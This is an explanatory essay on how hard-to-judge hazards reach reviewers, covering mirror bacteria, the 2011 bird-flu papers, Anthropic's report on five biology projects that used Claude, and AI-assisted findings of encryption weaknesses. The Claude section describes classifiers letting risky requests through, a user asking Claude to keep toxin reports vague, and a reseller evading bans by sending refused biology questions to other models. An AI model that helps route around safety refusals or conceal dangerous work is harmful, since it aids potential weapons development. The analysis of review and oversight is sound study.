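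*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) traces the first warning about mirror life to 1992, when a team reported making the first mirror-image protein. Chemists at Purdue University responded with a brief comment that mirror organisms, if they escaped from a laboratory, would be immune to attack by normal life. A 2010 article in *Wired* repeated the concern, but biologists didn't examine it seriously because making a whole mirror cell seemed far beyond their abilities.

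In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, told Ornes. Zadeh (2026) reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that a team including the biochemist Kate Adamala then won grants of about $4 million. Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

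Ethicists attended the meeting, but nobody there had the knowledge to see the problem. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was present. Chemists and synthetic biologists also knew little about each other's progress, so each group thought a mirror cell was further away than it was.

### Who raised the alarm

The investigation that led to the 2024 warning began with people looking for unlisted dangers. Around 2016, researchers at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and someone there suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt to study this and other risks. Esvelt had helped invent the gene drive, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population, so he was used to asking what a self-spreading organism would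 do after it escaped. As he read about immunology and what eats bacteria, he began to worry that a mirror cell could cause infections that nothing would stop.

Esvelt wasn't an expert in most of these fields. In February 2022, at a restaurant near Washington, he described his reasoning to David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious-disease specialist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he consulted privately. Ornes quotes Relman as saying, "Something about it was new to every person."

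Relman, the chemist Jack Szostak, and a group that included Adamala then looked for an argument that mirror life would be safe. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

Even a specialist in the right field could get the answer wrong at first. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, wasn't worried when he heard about mirror life in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies, and that the receptors they use are handed. If a research system had escalated the idea to an immunologist and asked for a quick ruling, it might well have received Hand's first answer.

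The concern therefore arose from reasoning about consequences, not from any resemblance to a listed agent. That reasoning needed chemistry to establish what a mirror cell would be, immunology to predict how a body would respond, and ecology to predict what would happen outdoors. Most of the relevant facts were already public but were spread across different fields. The review also took much longer than a reviewer's afternoon, with almost three years passing between Esvelt's dinner with Relman and the published warning.

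### The December 2024 warning

Adamala, Esvelt, Glass, Hand, Relman, Szostak and 32 other scientists published their article in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Their argument has four main steps.

1. Many immune defences depend on handedness, so they may fail to detect mirror bacteria or may respond weakly. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that the immune system needs, and they didn't reliably lead to antibodies.
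2. Bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying, in many different species.
3. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. They could persist in soil and water and keep infecting people, animals and plants.
4. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

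*Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) explains that a mirror bacterium would be extremely dangerous even without toxins or any of the other usual disease-causing traits, because any host whose immune system couldn't clear it effectively would be a warm environment with enough food for it to grow.

Only the first step has direct experimental support, from work on separate molecules rather than whole cells. The rest is a prediction about an organism that nobody has tested. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most of them began as sceptics, and some had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. Those researchers had a professional interest in finding the idea safe, which makes their change of mind more persuasive.

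They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that these wouldn't pose extraordinary dangers. This applies even to strains that depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, because the strains could evolve, people make mistakes, and someone could later remove the safeguard. They also want controls on a few key precursors. But they recommend no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, and they want most work on synthetic cells of normal handedness to continue.

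### Responses in 2025 and 2026

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. An ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced it wouldn't fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy did the same in November 2025. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety judged that mirror bacteria could pose serious risks and called for a broad public debate.

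In February 2026, WHO accepted in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but said that mirror molecules "are not a focus of concern". That month, NTI and a Chinese arms-control association jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. In March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for clear red lines and better monitoring well before mirror life becomes feasible. According to UNU, the UN's university, the board considers the risk from mirror molecules low and the risk from mirror life that can copy itself "extraordinarily high".

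Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by applying a framework they had developed for experiments with infectious agents. An existing method for weighing risks and benefits could therefore handle mirror bacteria once somebody had identified the danger.

According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026), no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. But the measures described here are recommendations and funding decisions, which can't stop a determined laboratory that has its own money. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt would need "something with teeth". She wants funders and scientific publishers to enforce it, because researchers depend on both, but she acknowledges that this would stop only legitimate work.

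### The sceptics' case

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. The scientists who issued the warning largely agree about the difficulty and put the capability at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove hard. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. The disagreement over timing affects how urgently governments need to act, but not how dangerous the organism would be.

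Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He argues that they would be badly suited to this world because they would face fierce competition and couldn't use most of the food that natural bacteria eat. The counterargument is that mirror bacteria could use nutrients that have no handedness, and that even slow growth would let them multiply if little killed them. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 100% a day and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. If mirror bacteria grew at only 10% a day but died at 2%, their numbers would rise by 8% a day and double about every nine days. If they died at 11%, their numbers would fall, and Ellington would be right. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

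Other critics point out that sugar chains called glycans occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, even on disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system can recognise both. This objection identifies a specific defence that might still work, so Esvelt is too dismissive in saying that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. Laboratories could test the defence using only mirror molecules, and both sides favour such experiments.

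The dispute over lost research is harder to settle. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) describes a Japanese symposium where speakers expected mirror life to speed up work on new drugs and materials. WHO replies that improved chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules without living cells. That answers the case for mirror bacteria better than it answers Zhu, who wants to produce medicines more efficiently by building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the cell's protein-making machine. Adamala and others would stop research short of a mirror ribosome because they think building one would bring a mirror organism much closer. Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome would still be far from a mirror organism, and prefers guidelines covering all unnatural molecules and organisms that might threaten health.

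Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that the warning distracts from real, measurable threats and risks becoming "the boy who cried wolf". The simplest defence of a ban is open to this complaint. If an escaped mirror bacterium would do a million times as much harm as a ban would, the ban is justified whenever the chance of that harm is above about one in a million. Anyone could use the same arithmetic to block useful research by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The case against mirror bacteria is stronger because each step is specific enough for specialists to challenge, and their main benefits are available in other ways.

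### What a detector would have had to notice in 2020

Nobody ran a hazard detector on mirror bacteria in 2020, so what follows is inference. Suppose an automated research system had proposed making a mirror copy of a harmless laboratory bacterium, and the system's safety check covered only the hazards that experts then recognised.

| What the check looks for | What it would have found | Likely ruling |
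|---|---|---|
| A listed agent, as in DNA screening | No match | Allow |
| Toxins or other disease-causing traits | None | Allow |
| Anything unlike the training data | A new kind of cell, if the data recorded handedness | Escalate, along with harmless mirror drugs |
| Something that can multiply and that normal defences may not stop | Both conditions met | Escalate |

The check for unfamiliar items could easily have failed. A molecule and its mirror image contain the same atoms with the same connections, so under a similarity measure that ignored handedness, a molecule with 40 features would share all 40 with its mirror image. Their Tanimoto similarity would be 40/(40 + 40 − 40) = 1, a perfect match.

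To use the last check, the system would have had to ask what normally keeps a bacterium's numbers down and whether each of those limits would still work. This check needs no list of dangerous organisms. It would let most mirror drugs through, because they resist being broken down but can't multiply. It would also catch the plastic-digesting gene if the system noticed that nothing would keep the gene inside its original host. But the question looks obvious partly because the answer is now known, and a system that asked a hundred like it would raise many false alarms.

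A language model trained on the scientific literature in 2020 would probably have had most of the necessary facts, and perhaps the 1992 warning. Unlike the people at the NSF workshop, it wouldn't have been confined to one discipline. But if its developers had trained it to predict expert reviewers' rulings, the workshop would have been a training example in which about 30 experts recommended the project.

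The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria is probably in current models' training data, so their answers wouldn't settle whether they could have recognised the danger without it. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before the warning and ask it to assess mirror bacteria alongside many harmless proposals that sounded just as strange.

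## Three escalated findings on which reviewers were unsure or divided

The specialists who examined mirror bacteria mostly came to agree after almost three years. Other reviewers have had to decide sooner and with less agreement. In late 2011, a US advisory board had several weeks to judge whether two papers on bird flu were safe to publish. In 2026, staff at Anthropic had to judge whether five research projects that used Claude were legitimate science, and US agencies had to decide how much to tell the public about newly found weaknesses in internet encryption.

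### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had made a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects.

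The US government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that people could misuse. David Relman, who later looked for mistakes in the argument about mirror bacteria, was a member. The board could only advise. In December 2011, the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. In a statement that both journals published the next month, the board argued that a pandemic could do so much harm that the risk outweighed the benefits of full publication.

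The board also wanted the missing details shared privately with health officials and scientists who had a good reason to see them. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and export-control and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to build one. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year.

WHO held a meeting of 22 people in Geneva that February. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay rather than shortened versions quickly, mainly because the details could help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in viruses already circulating among birds. They also thought shortened papers would be of little use without a working way to share the omitted details. They wanted the delay so that officials could explain the research to the public and review the safety of the laboratories. The participants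 included Fouchier, Kawaoka, journal editors, funders and representatives of countries that had supplied virus samples, so many of them had a stake in publication.

The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, that new evidence suggested knowing the details could improve surveillance, and that countries would cooperate against pandemics only if scientists shared their results. Fouchier had also explained that his virus was less deadly in ferrets than early reports had suggested. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence.

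Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that produced its result. NIH staff ran the board, and NIH had funded the research. His complaint makes the reversal harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the majority was wrong. Between December and March, the papers and the evidence about surveillance changed, and the plan for private sharing failed. Any of these could have justified a different answer even if the first one was right at the time.

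A vote of 12 to 6 is stronger evidence if the members reached their views independently. Suppose they did, each had a 60% chance of being right, and publication started out as likely to be safe as not. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favor of its side by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and opposing votes cancel. A margin of six gives odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, a 92% chance that the majority is right. But the members had read the same papers and heard the same speakers. If their 18 votes carried only as much information as three independent votes split 2 to 1, the chance would be 60%.

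A majority vote also gives both possible mistakes equal weight. With the losses used earlier, 1,000 for releasing something hazardous and 10 for refusing something harmless, the board should favour publication only if the chance of serious harm is below about 1%. Even 18 independent votes would leave it at 8%. But if withholding the details would badly weaken surveillance, and the loss from refusal were 500 instead of 10, the limit would rise to 500/1,500, or 33%. The 18 independent votes would then justify publication, but the three-vote version, with its 40% chance of error, would not. Members with the same estimate of the danger could therefore have voted differently because they disagreed about the benefit of publishing.

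Nobody could safely test whether these viruses would spread among people, whereas reviewers of drug impurities can settle many of their disputes with an Ames test. No attack or accident based on the papers is known, but that doesn't settle the argument, because there would probably be none even if publication had created a small risk of a catastrophe.

### Five biology projects that used Claude

The bird flu board knew who had done the research and why, but Anthropic's reviewers often didn't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five projects that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and wrote that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm.

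| Project | What the safety classifier did | What reviewers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application for work on making chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked the requests | The work was to take place at a military institute |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models | A credible institution, but a user hiding their identity |
| Funding application on how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Let it through | The stated experiment would weaken a virus |
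| Collection and redesign of venom molecules | Let most of it through | The aim was new painkillers, but some of the molecules could paralyse |
| Redesign of toxins | Let most of it through | The user asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about the toxins |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a funding application. Claude had not answered, but staff investigated because of the military connection. They traced the request to a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life-science researchers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the other four projects. Its investigators generally get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*.

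Investigators could read some of the conversations and examine email addresses, login records and network traffic. They inferred from labels on the bird flu data that the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus, but the investigators couldn't visit the laboratory or interview the researcher. The chikungunya platform also used a service that stored no conversations, so investigators couldn't see much of what its customers had asked.

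Anthropic banned the accounts. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and notified other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days and began sending other companies' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains.

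For the venom and toxin projects, Anthropic's stated reason for the ban was that the users were in countries where it doesn't offer its service. That rule let the company act quickly against suspicious work without deciding whether the research was dangerous. A scientist doing the same research in a permitted country wouldn't have broken this rule.

### Why reading the conversations didn't reveal the purpose

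The smallpox-family application shows why more careful reading might not have helped. Its author wanted to find viral genes that switch off an immune defence, and to confirm that removing one of them makes a virus weaker. That finding would be useful both to someone developing a vaccine, who needs to know which gene to remove, and to someone developing a weapon, who needs to know which to keep. The experiment and its description could be identical in both cases.

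Users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If a reviewer had asked one of them what an experiment was for, even an honest answer would have been false.

The outside experts who commented were less convinced than Anthropic that the projects looked suspicious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious by itself. He added that armed forces, including the US military, fund research on infections that endanger their troops. He would judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's earlier publications, the institution,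 the funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. He couldn't check any of these because Anthropic withheld the names.

The hidden identities are weaker evidence than they seem. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, pointed out that legitimate researchers in a blocked country might evade the block to get the same help as their American and European counterparts. Everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to evade the block. Anthropic had searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If one of the 35 belonged to a weapons programme and all 35 evaded the block, the evasion would leave each effort's probability of being the weapons one at 1/35, or about 3%.

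Asking Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague is better evidence, because not everyone would do it. If weapons scientists were five times as likely as others to make such a request, the probability that the requester is one would rise to 5/(5 + 34), or about 13%. That would justify further investigation, but an innocent explanation would still be much more likely.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases. He objected that the company's efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires companies to evaluate such models for national-security risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the government to review new models itself. A government reviewer could have records of funding and weapons programmes that a company lacks, but would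 still have to interpret research with more than one use.

The automatic checks stopped less than Gounder suggests in presenting the episode as Anthropic blocking five worrying chats. They blocked the chikungunya requests and kept the bird flu work on weaker models, but let the smallpox-family application through and hardly interfered with the last two projects. Anthropic says this was intended, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known catastrophic weapons. It concludes that a classifier can't identify a user's intent in technical work of this kind, and proposes giving the strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. DNA suppliers do something similar when they follow up a flagged order. Anthropic also sells this access, so its conclusion deserves outside scrutiny, but the smallpox-family case supports it.

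### Weaknesses in internet encryption

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are quick to set up and extremely slow to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards based on different problems. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography. They said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, have always existed, and don't affect the post-quantum standards.

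News reports have tended to credit AI models with the discovery. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, writes that unreleased models found the flaws. The companies say that researchers found them while testing such models, and don't describe any model that stopped work to ask for a ruling. The researchers were testing what the models could do against cryptography, so they didn't need to be told that a successful attack would be hazardous. People escalated the finding, and the difficult decision was what to do with it.

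The companies told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, says his company also received a briefing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. The two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders can't work out how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

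The public first heard of the findings on 2 December, in notices that seemed to disagree about their seriousness.

| Source | Date of statement | Description |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, to owners of national security systems | 2 December | With quantum computing, "a significant threat"; they should "immediately accelerate" the switch |
| ONCD, NSA, and CISA, to the public | 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
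| NIST | 3 December | Confident in the post-quantum standards, but organisations should "aggressively accelerate" the switch |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

NSA issued the stronger warning alone. It signed the milder one with the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). NIST (2026) mentioned only the results that Anthropic had reported, which Soghoian takes to mean a separate paper, not the secret findings. Constantin reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the British centre told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.

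These descriptions can all be true, because the danger depends on how long the information has to stay secret. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Suppose an attack becomes practical in ten years. A card payment made today would be safe because the card will have expired, but a diplomatic message that must stay secret for 25 years would not be, so it needs better protection now.

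"Weakness" also covers a wide range of severity. The best publicly known attack on a common type of encryption, elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. A new method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major discovery, and cryptographers might call the system broken, but the attack would still take 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would take two weeks. The public notices don't show how severe the new findings are, or even whether they concern elliptic curves.

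### What people did with the missing information

With so little detail, people guessed. Prince advised people to assume that both main kinds of older encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the guidance accompanying the NSA's notice that someone might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", and pointed out that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

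Some of these readings go beyond what the guidance supports. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but doesn't say that anyone has broken them. It suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet.

Investors reacted before anyone had confirmed much. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. An unnamed US official said that people didn't have to hoard food. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they still advised businesses to switch encryption quickly.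 Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption without enough planning and testing, and to bring down important systems.

Another finding from the same week was handled much more openly. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, after showing the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. It said the results had no practical effect on today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. The cryptographers published their own assessment and agreed that the work was interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Their review didn't prevent all the confusion, since rumours about AI and encryption were already spreading, but anyone with the expertise could check the claim. This openness was easier to allow because the attack was only theoretical.

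### When secrecy is worth its cost

The reviewers in these episodes were unsure about different things, so more time or more experts would not have helped equally.

| | Bird flu papers | Biology projects | Encryption weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uncertainty | How large the hazard was, and how useful the details were | What the users intended | What to disclose |
| What could reduce it | Further research on the virus and on surveillance | Checks on the scientists, institutions and funding | Knowing who else could find the weaknesses, and how fast systems can switch |
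| What reviewers withheld | At first, the details needed to repeat the work | Names, places and biological agents | Algorithms, methods and dates |
| What followed | Publication about six months after the first ruling | Bans, which at least one operator evaded | A public warning to switch faster |

A system that escalates a finding should therefore show the reviewer which kind of doubt prompted the escalation. For the plastic-digesting bacteria, an ecologist could consider where the gene might spread, but would have no special expertise in judging the customer's honesty. If the gene turned out to be dangerous, someone would also have to decide whether to publish it so that others could watch for it.

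One clear advantage of secrecy is that reviewers can end it later, while they can't take back a published method. This supports the bird flu board's first ruling and the decision to withhold the attacks on encryption. Software companies can often repair an ordinary flaw within weeks, and researchers commonly give them about 90 days before publishing it. Replacing cryptography takes far longer. A presidential order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, as Matishak and Martin report. The NSA adds that some equipment can't be updated and will have to be replaced.

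But a secret loses its value once someone else discovers it. Two companies found the encryption weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. If the chance of another discovery were 5% a month, the secret would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of lasting a year and less than a 1% chance of lasting the eight years until the end of 2034. The real rate is unknown, and two American companies with similar models may not be typical. Even so, secrecy can probably provide time for the switch but not replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to agree, because they now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

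It also matters whether defenders need what reviewers are withholding. Laboratories that watched for dangerous flu viruses wanted the details that the board had first tried to hold back. Someone who runs a bank's computers needs to know which algorithms to replace first, but not how to attack them. Naming the affected algorithms would help with that and end some of the speculation, but it would also tell attackers where to look. The recommended replacement is the same whichever older algorithm is weak, so the government can give useful advice without names. However, organisations that can't replace everything at once then have to guess at their priorities.

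Publishing everything about the biology projects could have exposed scientists who had done nothing wrong, but Anthropic published too little for Koblentz and others to judge its suspicions. It could have shown the names in confidence to independent biodefence experts and published their conclusions, much as it let outside cryptographers examine its lattice research. This review would take longer than a ban, but the ban could come first.

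### Reviewers with something to gain

Secrecy makes reviewers' own interests harder to notice. NIH had paid for the bird flu research and ran the board that judged it, but Osterholm had attended the meetings and could object in public. Few people outside government can check the NSA's judgement about the encryption weaknesses.

Soghoian points out that an agency that reads foreign messages may benefit from a weakness it ought to help repair. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for spying, and he thinks it leans towards keeping them. He also asks whether NSA already knew about these weaknesses, but there is no public evidence that it did. In December the agency urged everyone to switch, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of this suspicion, because switching makes a weakness less useful for spying. Edoardo Persichetti,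 a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that he was surprised by NSA's warning and considered it "quite rare".

The rules for future findings may matter more. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any further work. These include requiring security clearances for researchers and giving the agency a "first look" at findings. A first look could stop a dangerous attack from leaking, but it would also let the reviewer with the strongest interest in secrecy see findings before anyone who might disagree.

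The companies also have an interest in continuing to test their models. Their joint statement argues that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is reasonable if the companies report what they find and keep it secure, but outsiders can't yet check whether they do either.

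A real reviewer, unlike the idealised mentors of learning theory, may want a particular answer. Letting a second body with different interests see the same evidence and publish any disagreement, without revealing the method, would partly remedy this. For the encryption weaknesses, the second body could be a group of academic cryptographers allowed to say how serious the findings are. Six dissenting votes on the bird flu board didn't stop publication, but they showed everyone else that the question was still open.
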